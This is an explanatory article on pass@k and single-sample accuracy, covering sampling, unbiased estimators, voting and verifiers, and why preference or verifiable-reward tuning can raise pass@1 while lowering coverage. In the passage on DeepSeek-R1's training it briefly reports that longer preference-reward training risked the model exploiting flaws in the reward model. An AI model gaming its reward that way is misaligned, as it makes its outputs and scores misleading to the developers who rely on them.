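# Pass@k and single-sample accuracy as measures of latent capability, before and after preference tuning

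## What the two scores measure

Pass@k and single-sample accuracy are two ways of scoring a language model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks. Single-sample accuracy, usually written pass@1, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct. Both scores are averaged over the problems in a test set. At a stated large k, pass@k is also called coverage, because it is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k samples.

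The two scores can differ widely. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts scores 2% on it with one answer and 87% with a hundred. Some researchers interpret such a gap as latent capability, an ability to produce correct answers that a single answer usually does not show. This interpretation became contentious when researchers compared models before and after tuning. Training on human preferences or on automatically checked answers tends to raise pass@1. In some experiments it has also lowered pass@k at large k, so that the starting checkpoint (the model before this training) scores higher than the tuned model when both get enough attempts. Researchers disagree about what this shows, and much of their evidence concerns training on checkable answers rather than preferences.

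### From next-token probabilities to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*). For example, a ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.35. A model and a question therefore define a probability distribution over all possible answers. Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution, one token at a time.

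Temperature changes the probability distribution from which the sampler draws each token. The model outputs a number u_i, called a logit, for each token i. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature t and makes the probability of token i proportional to exp(u_i/t). As t approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as t grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability, as *HPC-Coder* (2023) notes. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2.

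Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, in bits. The three tokens above have an entropy of 1.30 bits at temperature 1, 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and 1.50 at temperature 2. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and 1.58 when three options are equally likely. It also varies from step to step within one answer. Holtzman and colleagues show contexts in which dozens of next words are reasonable and others in which one or a few tokens hold almost all the probability.

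Many evaluations add nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to stop models from producing incoherent text. At each step, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.95, and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token can never appear, and so can't count toward either score, however many samples the evaluator draws.

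### One sampled answer and one greedy answer

Many published accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Greedy decoding returns the same answer each time (small numerical effects aside), so its score on any one problem is 0 or 1. Pass@1 averages correctness over the model's distribution of answers, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. For example, if an answer is one token long, the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, and five wrong ones have 0.12 each, greedy accuracy is 1 and pass@1 is 0.4. If a single wrong answer instead has a probability of 0.45, greedy accuracy drops to 0 and pass@1 is still 0.4. The two scores differ more with longer answers, because a likely first token can lead to continuations that are each unlikely, and greedy decoding may miss the most likely complete answer.

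*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 for seven models. On HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8% over 128 samples. On GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, it scored 67.6% with greedy decoding and 64.4% with sampling. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, sampling scored higher, 50.7% to 47.8%. The paper also shows a GSM8K problem that Qwen2-7B-Instruct solves with greedy decoding but gets wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Part of the HumanEval gap must come from the temperature, since sampled accuracy converges on greedy accuracy as the temperature falls towards 0.

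For models that write long chains of reasoning, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that greedy decoding also leads to more repetition and large swings between checkpoints. DeepSeek therefore samples between 4 and 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6 and reports their average correctness as pass@1. The extra samples make the average more precise but don't give the model more chances to succeed. A later comparison suggests that the gap between greedy and sampled scores depends on the model. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, scored two small models both ways on six mathematics benchmarks. The greedy and sampled averages were within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math, but 12 to 18 points apart for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

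Pass@1 scores are noisy when evaluators sample few responses per question. In *Light-R1* (2025), repeated runs of one model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer responses per question, and by about 1 point with 64. A two-point gain in pass@1 after tuning could therefore be noise if the evaluators drew 16 or fewer responses per question.

### At least one success in k

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. It depends on the model, the sampling settings and the verifier, which is whatever decides that an answer is correct: unit tests, a proof checker or an answer key. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

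pass@k for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score for a test set is the average of this quantity over its problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation step by step. A similar-looking measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k samples are correct.

The idea behind pass@k comes from code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ programs and checked them against test cases. They measured its "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which it found an accepted program within B trials. Their best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about 25% for the top translation alone. The system tried candidate programs roughly in order of decreasing probability and never repeated one, so the trials were not independent samples.

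The present form of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's report on Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues scored programs by whether they worked rather than by their resemblance to a reference solution. They wrote HumanEval, a set of problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and counted a problem as solved if any of k independent samples passed. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. According to *Don't Pass@k* (2025), HumanEval made pass@k the standard measure for generated code.

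Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, respectively. Putting those values into the formula shows how much the effect of more attempts varies between problems.

| Success probability of one sample | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
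| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The easy problem's pass@k is close to 1 after a few samples, and most of the increase between 10 and 100 samples comes from the hardest problem. The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Applying it to the average success rate of 0.358 would give a pass@10 of 0.988 instead of 0.631.

Temperature affects the two scores differently. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to higher temperatures making the samples more diverse, which helps pass@k because only one sample in the set has to succeed. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one of them for reasons unrelated to what either can do at its best temperature.

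### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem and record whether any is correct. Its result is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

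Suppose an evaluator draws 10 answers to a problem, finds 3 correct and wants to estimate pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Substituting 3/10 for the success probability p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 is simpler but biased, and gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

Three correct answers out of 10 do not establish that p is 0.3, so the shortcut's estimate of 0.832 is not necessarily better just because it equals the true pass@5 for p = 0.3. The fair test of an estimator is its average over many repetitions. Suppose p is 0.3 and the evaluator repeatedly draws 10 answers. The number of correct answers will vary, but the estimates from the combinatorial formula will average exactly the true pass@5 of 0.832, while those from the shortcut will average 0.760. The shortcut is biased downwards because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k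 flattens as p rises, so a count below the average lowers the estimate by more than a count equally far above the average raises it. Chen and colleagues also explain the bias in terms of sampling. The shortcut amounts to drawing k answers from the pool of n with replacement, so a group may contain the same wrong answer twice, and the repeated answer adds no new chance of success.

The formula 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. The number of correct samples, c, equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). When c = i, the share of all-wrong groups of k samples is C(n − i, k)/C(n, k), and multiplying this share by C(n, i) gives C(n − k, i). The expected share of all-wrong groups is therefore (1 − p)^k times the sum, over i, of the probabilities of i successes in n − k draws. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the expected share is (1 − p)^k and the expected value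 of the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k.

The pass@k estimate is unbiased but can still be noisy. When k equals n, the number of answers sampled, the formula only records whether any answer was correct and loses the precision gained by sampling more than k answers. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) works out the worst-case sampling error and recommends an n of two to four times k. The formula also needs the n answers to be independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases as n, which makes the result a measure of the test suite.

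### Having a correct answer and finding it

Pass@k credits a model with a problem if any of its k samples is correct, but a user without an answer key still has to choose among them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, whether a correct sample exists, from precision, whether anyone can identify it. In the Codex report, a single sample from Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%, so most of the gain from sampling depended on having the tests.

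Best-of-N selection means drawing N answers, scoring each one and submitting the answer with the highest score. The score may come from a verifier or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is. With a perfect verifier, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses verifiers that accept wrong answers at some rate f and shows that the loss from these false acceptances is at most about N times f. An imperfect verifier therefore does almost as well as a perfect one when N is small, but accuracy stops improving at large N. Accuracy suffers most on problems the model rarely solves. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, then on the HumanEval problem with a success probability of 0.005, two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. A user who submits an accepted answer is right one time in three, and further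 sampling does not improve those odds.

Selecting answers with a reward model can even become less accurate with more samples. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) reports that best-of-N accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000. A larger pool gives the reward model more chances to overrate a wrong answer. Two runs of best-of-N on the same problem may also select different answers even when N is very large, according to *Majority of the Bests* (2025).

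Majority voting groups the samples by final answer and returns the most common one, so it needs no scorer. Despite the name, the winner does not need more than half of the votes, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out. The intuition, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that different lines of reasoning can lead to the one correct answer, while errors are likely to lead to different answers. The method appeared as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where it beat greedy decoding on arithmetic problems for all four models tested and kept improving up to 40 samples.

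With many samples, voting settles on the model's most common answer, and drawing more samples stops helping. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and five wrong ones have 0.12 each, a vote over many samples is almost always right. But if the correct answer has 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.45, the vote is almost always wrong, even though pass@10 on that problem is 0.97. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared voting with a trained verifier on problems where the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. Where correct answers were in the majority, voting was near-perfect and the verifier added nothing, but the verifier helped where they were a minority. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it cut selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K it gained only about one point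 overall.

Reports often list majority-vote accuracy, labelled maj@k or cons@k, beside pass@k. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) computes maj@4 and pass@4 from the same four samples, so the difference between them is the accuracy a perfect selector could add over majority voting.

### What each kind of training rewards

A base model has learned only to predict text. Training raises the probability it gives to the token that came next in a document, whether or not the text is correct, so a common mistake counts as much as a common truth. The model's distribution over answers reflects the variety of the people who wrote that text.

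Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the documents. The model trains on example answers that someone has chosen, learning to match them token by token. Chen and colleagues created Codex-S this way by training Codex further on correctly implemented standalone functions, and pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version used at Anthropic, in which crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. A second network, the preference model, learned to predict those choices. The language model then generated its own responses, and reinforcement learning made the ones that the preference model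 scored highly more likely. This training favours correct answers only to the extent that raters notice and prefer correctness.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but needs no separate preference model or sampling during training. For each pair, let d be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO trains the model to increase d above its value in the starting checkpoint, d_start. The loss is −log σ(β(d − d_start)), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. The loss depends only on the answers' relative probabilities, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

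Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) replaces the preference model with an automatic check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained this way from a base model with no SFT. One part of its reward was for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and another was for the required format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, here 16. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Leaving format aside, if 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and the update shifts probability toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. Over the whole run, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose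 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting brought accuracy to 86.7%. Because each answer is rewarded separately, the training maximises the success rate of a single sample on each problem. A group with one correct answer receives a sixteenth of the total reward of a fully correct group, though both would count as solved under pass@16.

Released models have usually gone through several of these stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the full DeepSeek-R1 was trained from an already fine-tuned checkpoint, first by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, then by SFT on roughly 800,000 samples, and then by a second round of reinforcement learning that added preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked teaching the model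 to exploit flaws in the reward model. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its base model therefore mixes the effects of SFT, RLVR and preference tuning, so a change in pass@k cannot be attributed to any one of them from that comparison alone.

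## Why one score can rise while the other falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting checkpoint solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.05. The tuned model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Pass@1 rises from 0.175 to 0.45. But with 100 samples, the starting checkpoint almost always solves both problems, while the tuned model can solve only A.

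| Samples per problem (k) | Pass@k, starting checkpoint | Pass@k, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The crossover comes at k = 5. Tuning raised the success probability by 0.6 on A and lowered it by only 0.05 on B, which benefits anyone who draws a single answer. At k = 100, the gain on A adds almost nothing because the starting checkpoint already solved A almost every time, while the loss on B reduces the expected number of problems solved by nearly one.

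### The spread of success probabilities

Pass@1 depends only on the mean success probability. Pass@k also depends on how success is spread over the problems, because a problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply near p = 0 and then flattens. The slope of this curve is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses as the value of a small improvement on a problem. At k = 100, the slope is 100 at p = 0, 0.62 at p = 0.05, and almost zero at p = 0.3. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 therefore adds 0.63 to a problem's pass@100, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 adds almost nothing.

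If a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.175 per sample, its average pass@10 is 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05, pass@10 falls to 0.69, and if they are 0.35 and 0, it falls to 0.49, although pass@1 stays at 0.175. The curve of pass@10 against success probability flattens as the probability rises, so by Jensen's inequality a wider spread around the same mean lowers the average. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the same curve to explain why more varied sampling helps at large k. The paper is right that a small gain on a hard problem outweighs an equal loss on an easy one. But it also cites Jensen's inequality for the claim that more variance in success probability can raise the aggregate score, and the inequality implies the opposite.

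If pass@k falls after tuning by more than sampling error, p must have fallen on at least some problems, because pass@k on any one problem rises with p. It may still be above zero on those problems, so the model may solve them if given more attempts. If the tuned model in the example solved B once in a thousand attempts, its pass@100 would be only 0.55, but its pass@3000 would be 0.98.

### What preference tuning aims at

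For preference tuning, one cause of the uneven gains is in the training objective. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to some prompt, π_ref(y) the starting checkpoint's probability for the same answer, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

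The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model departs from the starting one, and β sets the price of departing. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

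β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore π*, which multiplies the starting checkpoint's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales them to sum to 1.

For two answers y and y′, the constant Z cancels:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

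For a given β, a fixed difference in reward multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially with 1/β. If two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since π* gives some probability to every answer that the starting checkpoint could produce. The penalty does keep those probabilities above zero, so the zero for problem B is an idealisation. But if the correct answer's probability is one in a million, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it.

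Slocum and colleagues connect the reward to what raters prefer. The standard reward model assumes that raters choose y over y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers y, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimum for two answers becomes

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

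DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds for the preferred answer to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, which is odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 these become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the tuned model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. The formula gives the following shares when the starting checkpoint produces both answers equally often.

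| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the division of opinion among raters. At the lower values, an answer that only a slight majority prefers can take nearly all the probability. This can help when raters differ by mistake, because exaggerating the majority view removes noise, as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic preference data they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. But exaggerating the majority view does harm when the minority answer was worth keeping.

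The two-answer result is a theorem, but it describes the optimum and assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly. With more than two answers, it also assumes that one reward per answer can explain all the choices, which fails if raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In practice, training uses finite data and stops before reaching the optimum. The percentages in the table are those at the optimum, and a tuned model's percentages may be far from them.

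### When raters prefer the method that fails

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the harm to problem-solving with a hard geometry problem. Some answers use synthetic geometry, which reasons from figures and theorems, and others use coordinates. Raters favour the synthetic answers by 60 to 40, but only coordinates lead to the solution.

Suppose the starting checkpoint uses each method half the time and the coordinate method always works. Its pass@10 is then 1 − 0.5^10 = 0.999. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the synthetic method by 1.5^10, or about 58. The coordinate method's share of samples falls to about 1.7%, and pass@10 falls to about 0.16. This drop can happen even if the tuned model is still able to use coordinates, because it rarely starts an answer that way.

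On this one problem pass@1 falls too, from 0.5 to 0.017. Pass@1 can rise while pass@10 falls only if the preferred method is the right one more often than not. Suppose there are three such problems, two solvable only with synthetic geometry and one only with coordinates, and raters prefer synthetic geometry 60 to 40 on each. Pass@1 then rises from 0.5 to 0.66, while pass@10 falls from 0.999 to 0.72.

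Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, because its single coefficient controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting checkpoint. Their proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate coefficient for each. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising expected reward and describes the penalty as only opposing collapse. The formula for π* supports the second description more directly. A larger β always brings the optimum closer to the starting checkpoint, and with no penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. A narrower form of Slocum and colleagues' criticism still holds, since developers with a single coefficient cannot restore variety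 without weakening the reward's influence on the model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that whether a model keeps several kinds of answer in reinforcement learning depends more on the strength of the KL penalty and the size of the reward differences than on the direction of the KL divergence. Many researchers had assumed that the direction decided this. With the weak penalties in common use, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single type of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues regard collapse as the result of training reaching its target, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

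### Why a reward for correctness is different

GX-Chen and colleagues extend their argument to verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns the same reward. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the starting checkpoint. If one correct solution was a thousand times rarer than another, it remains a thousand times rarer, however low β is.

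This is a result about variety among correct answers, and pass@k does not measure that. One correct answer in the sample is enough, so a model that always gave the same correct solution would have a pass@k of 1. What matters for coverage is the total probability of all correct answers, and the exact optimum increases it. Give correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The formula for π* multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) before rescaling, so the new success probability is

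p* = p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

This exceeds p whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-problem example, β = 1 would raise A from 0.3 to 0.54 and B from 0.05 to 0.125. At β = 0.1 both would exceed 0.99. Because the new value is never below p, pass@k would be at least as high as before on every problem at every k, so no crossover could occur. A correctness reward with a sound verifier never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, but raters may prefer a wrong answer, and the optimum then shifts probability towards it.

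Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes this optimum. The division makes the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers about 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.01, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. In Mroueh's model, each round of training multiplies the starting checkpoint's odds of success by exp(gap/β), and the resulting p sets the gap for the next round. A starting p of 0 never changes, but Mroueh proves that if the starting p is strictly between 0 and 1, any value at which the process settles is higher.

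The proof covers an idealised version of GRPO. It leaves out the clipping that limits the size of each update, uses true success probabilities where real training has estimates from a few samples, and lets the model take any distribution on each prompt, independently of the other prompts. The process may also fail to settle, as happened in one of Mroueh's simulations with a starting p of 0.001 and a heavy penalty. A further theorem allows for errors but assumes their total stays small. Mroueh also trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K with a verifiable reward, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. In the plotted trajectories, questions with a starting success rate of 0 stayed close to 0.

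The exact theory predicts that verifiable-reward training increases coverage, but several experiments have found lower coverage. The explanation must be something the theory leaves out.

### Rare successes in small groups

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) looks for the cause in the small number of samples behind each update. It simplifies each problem to two families of answers, or modes, one always correct and the other always wrong. If the correct mode has a probability of 0.01 in the starting checkpoint, a training group of 8 answers contains no correct one 92.3% of the time.

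| Success probability p | Groups of 8 with no success | Average number of groups until one has a success | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 63 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 13 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 1.8 | 1.00 |

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem in one sample, it will probably solve it at least once in 256 samples, but correct answers will rarely appear during training. If training visits the problem 20 times, drawing 8 samples each time, and p does not change, there is a 20% chance that none of those samples is correct.

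Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct sample, so Zhou attributes the failure to absent evidence. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the same network and narrowing its output distribution. If these updates lower the probability of the correct mode far enough before training has sampled it, later groups are even less likely to contain it, and nothing raises its probability again.

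Zhou assumes that the model eventually produces only one mode per problem: the correct one if p was above some threshold before training, and the wrong one if it was below. A problem that starts at p = 0.3 and ends in the correct mode gains 0.7 in pass@1 and almost nothing in pass@256. A problem that starts at p = 0.01 and ends in the wrong mode loses only 0.01 in pass@1 but 0.92 in pass@256. Averaged over a set with both kinds of problem, pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@256 falls.

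Zhou proves this last step but says that the commitment itself is an assumption. No theorem shows that GRPO must reach that commitment, and Zhou does not estimate the threshold or track when it takes effect during training. Real problems also have more than two kinds of answer, and verifiers make mistakes.

Zhou tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in three separate runs. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop in pass@256 is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence comes from a separate diagnostic set of 3,000 problems, which Zhou sorted by how often the starting checkpoint solved them. On "boundary" problems, which the checkpoint solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, pass@256 fell by 39 points on average and by at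 least 36 in every run. The counts behind this result are harder to interpret, because one appendix table lists about 654 boundary problems as lost after training, while another lists only about 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels.

### Interference between problems

Small groups alone cannot account for the loss. If each problem had its own separate model, a problem with no successes would receive no updates, and its p would not change. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) makes this argument and draws a testable consequence from it. If problems were independent, a training run should never solve fewer of its own training questions than the starting checkpoint would with the same number of samples.

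Song, Kempe and Munos counted the questions solved and the distinct answers produced as they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on two sets of mathematics questions. At first, the models solved questions faster during training than through plain sampling from the starting checkpoint, but progress slowed and eventually fell behind. They also produced fewer distinct answers during training, even on questions they had not yet solved. Because those questions had supplied no reward signal, the researchers infer that the loss of variety spread from the solved questions.

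The spreading is possible because all problems share one set of parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write down the effect of a single small update. Suppose that training adjusts the model on answer y to problem x. For an answer y′ to a different problem x′, the log-probability changes by approximately

learning rate × K × A.

Here A is the advantage of y, its reward relative to the rest of the group. K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and measures how far those gradients point in the same direction. Reinforcing a correct answer to x makes y′ less likely if K is negative, and so does penalising a wrong answer to x if K is positive. When y′ is a correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference. The formula is a standard first-order approximation and holds for small steps. It does not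 determine the sign of K, which has to be measured.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that interference harms hard problems more than easy ones because the model trains on its own samples. In the expected update, an answer's contribution is proportional to its current probability, so common correct answers dominate. In a simple model with one correct and one wrong answer, a problem's contribution to the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. This makes it 21 times as large at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.01. GRPO's normalisation reduces the ratio to about 4.6. As the model improves on easy problems, it samples more correct answers to them, and these continue to drive changes to the network. Hard problems produce few correct answers to counteract those changes.

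This "winner-take-all" pattern was known before language models were trained this way. *Ray Interference* (2019) describes it in reinforcement learning generally and gives two conditions for it: learning one part of a task must harm the others, and the speed of learning each part must depend on current performance on that part. Systems that store each case separately, without shared parameters, have few such problems. The paper predicts a delay, since the learner turns to the next part once it has mastered the dominant one. Zhou's account implies a more lasting loss, because by the time the easy problems stop producing updates, the model may no longer sample any correct answers to the hard ones.

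Nguyen and colleagues measured interference during GRPO training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They collected answers from the starting checkpoint before training and tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. These changes became more negative as training went on. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@256 dropped below the starting checkpoint's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 fell more when interference was stronger.

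The correlation fits the account but does not establish that interference causes the fall, because interference and the fall both grow with the length of training. The measurement also differs from what pass@k depends on, since a model can become less likely to reproduce the starting checkpoint's correct solutions and still solve the problem by writing other ones.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR* comes closer to a causal test. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on verifiable rewards with 8 samples per problem, and restricted the updates to problems with a chosen number of successes. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting checkpoint's on two harder benchmarks. Updating on problems the model already solved could lower it, and the drops tended to be larger for problems with more successes. These runs rewarded correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with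 −1, so a group of eight wrong answers still pushed the model away from those answers. Under ordinary GRPO, the same group would have had no effect. The result supports the claim that updates on solved problems reduce coverage elsewhere, but it does not show that GRPO would improve with harder training problems.

In the same experiments, pass@1 gained little from the later part of a run. Between epochs 5 and 20 of unrestricted training, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, two sets of difficult quantitative problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems with at least seven successes in eight samples made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. Zhou found something similar in a single run, where the checkpoint from step 300 had the same pass@1 as the final checkpoint from step 1,000 but had lost 16 points on boundary problems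 instead of 39.

The KL penalty does little to protect a rare correct answer from this drift. It weights each answer by the tuned model's own probability, so an answer the model has stopped giving hardly counts. Removing a correct answer with p = 0.01 and sharing its probability among the other answers, in proportion to their own probabilities, adds only 0.01 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that lowers the objective by 0.001, on top of the 0.01 in lost reward. Many experiments omit the penalty, including Zhou's main GRPO runs and those in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR*. In one run, Zhou found that a KL penalty cut the loss on boundary problems from 39 points to 18. A more targeted version of this remedy anchors the model to its starting checkpoint only on problems it rarely solves.

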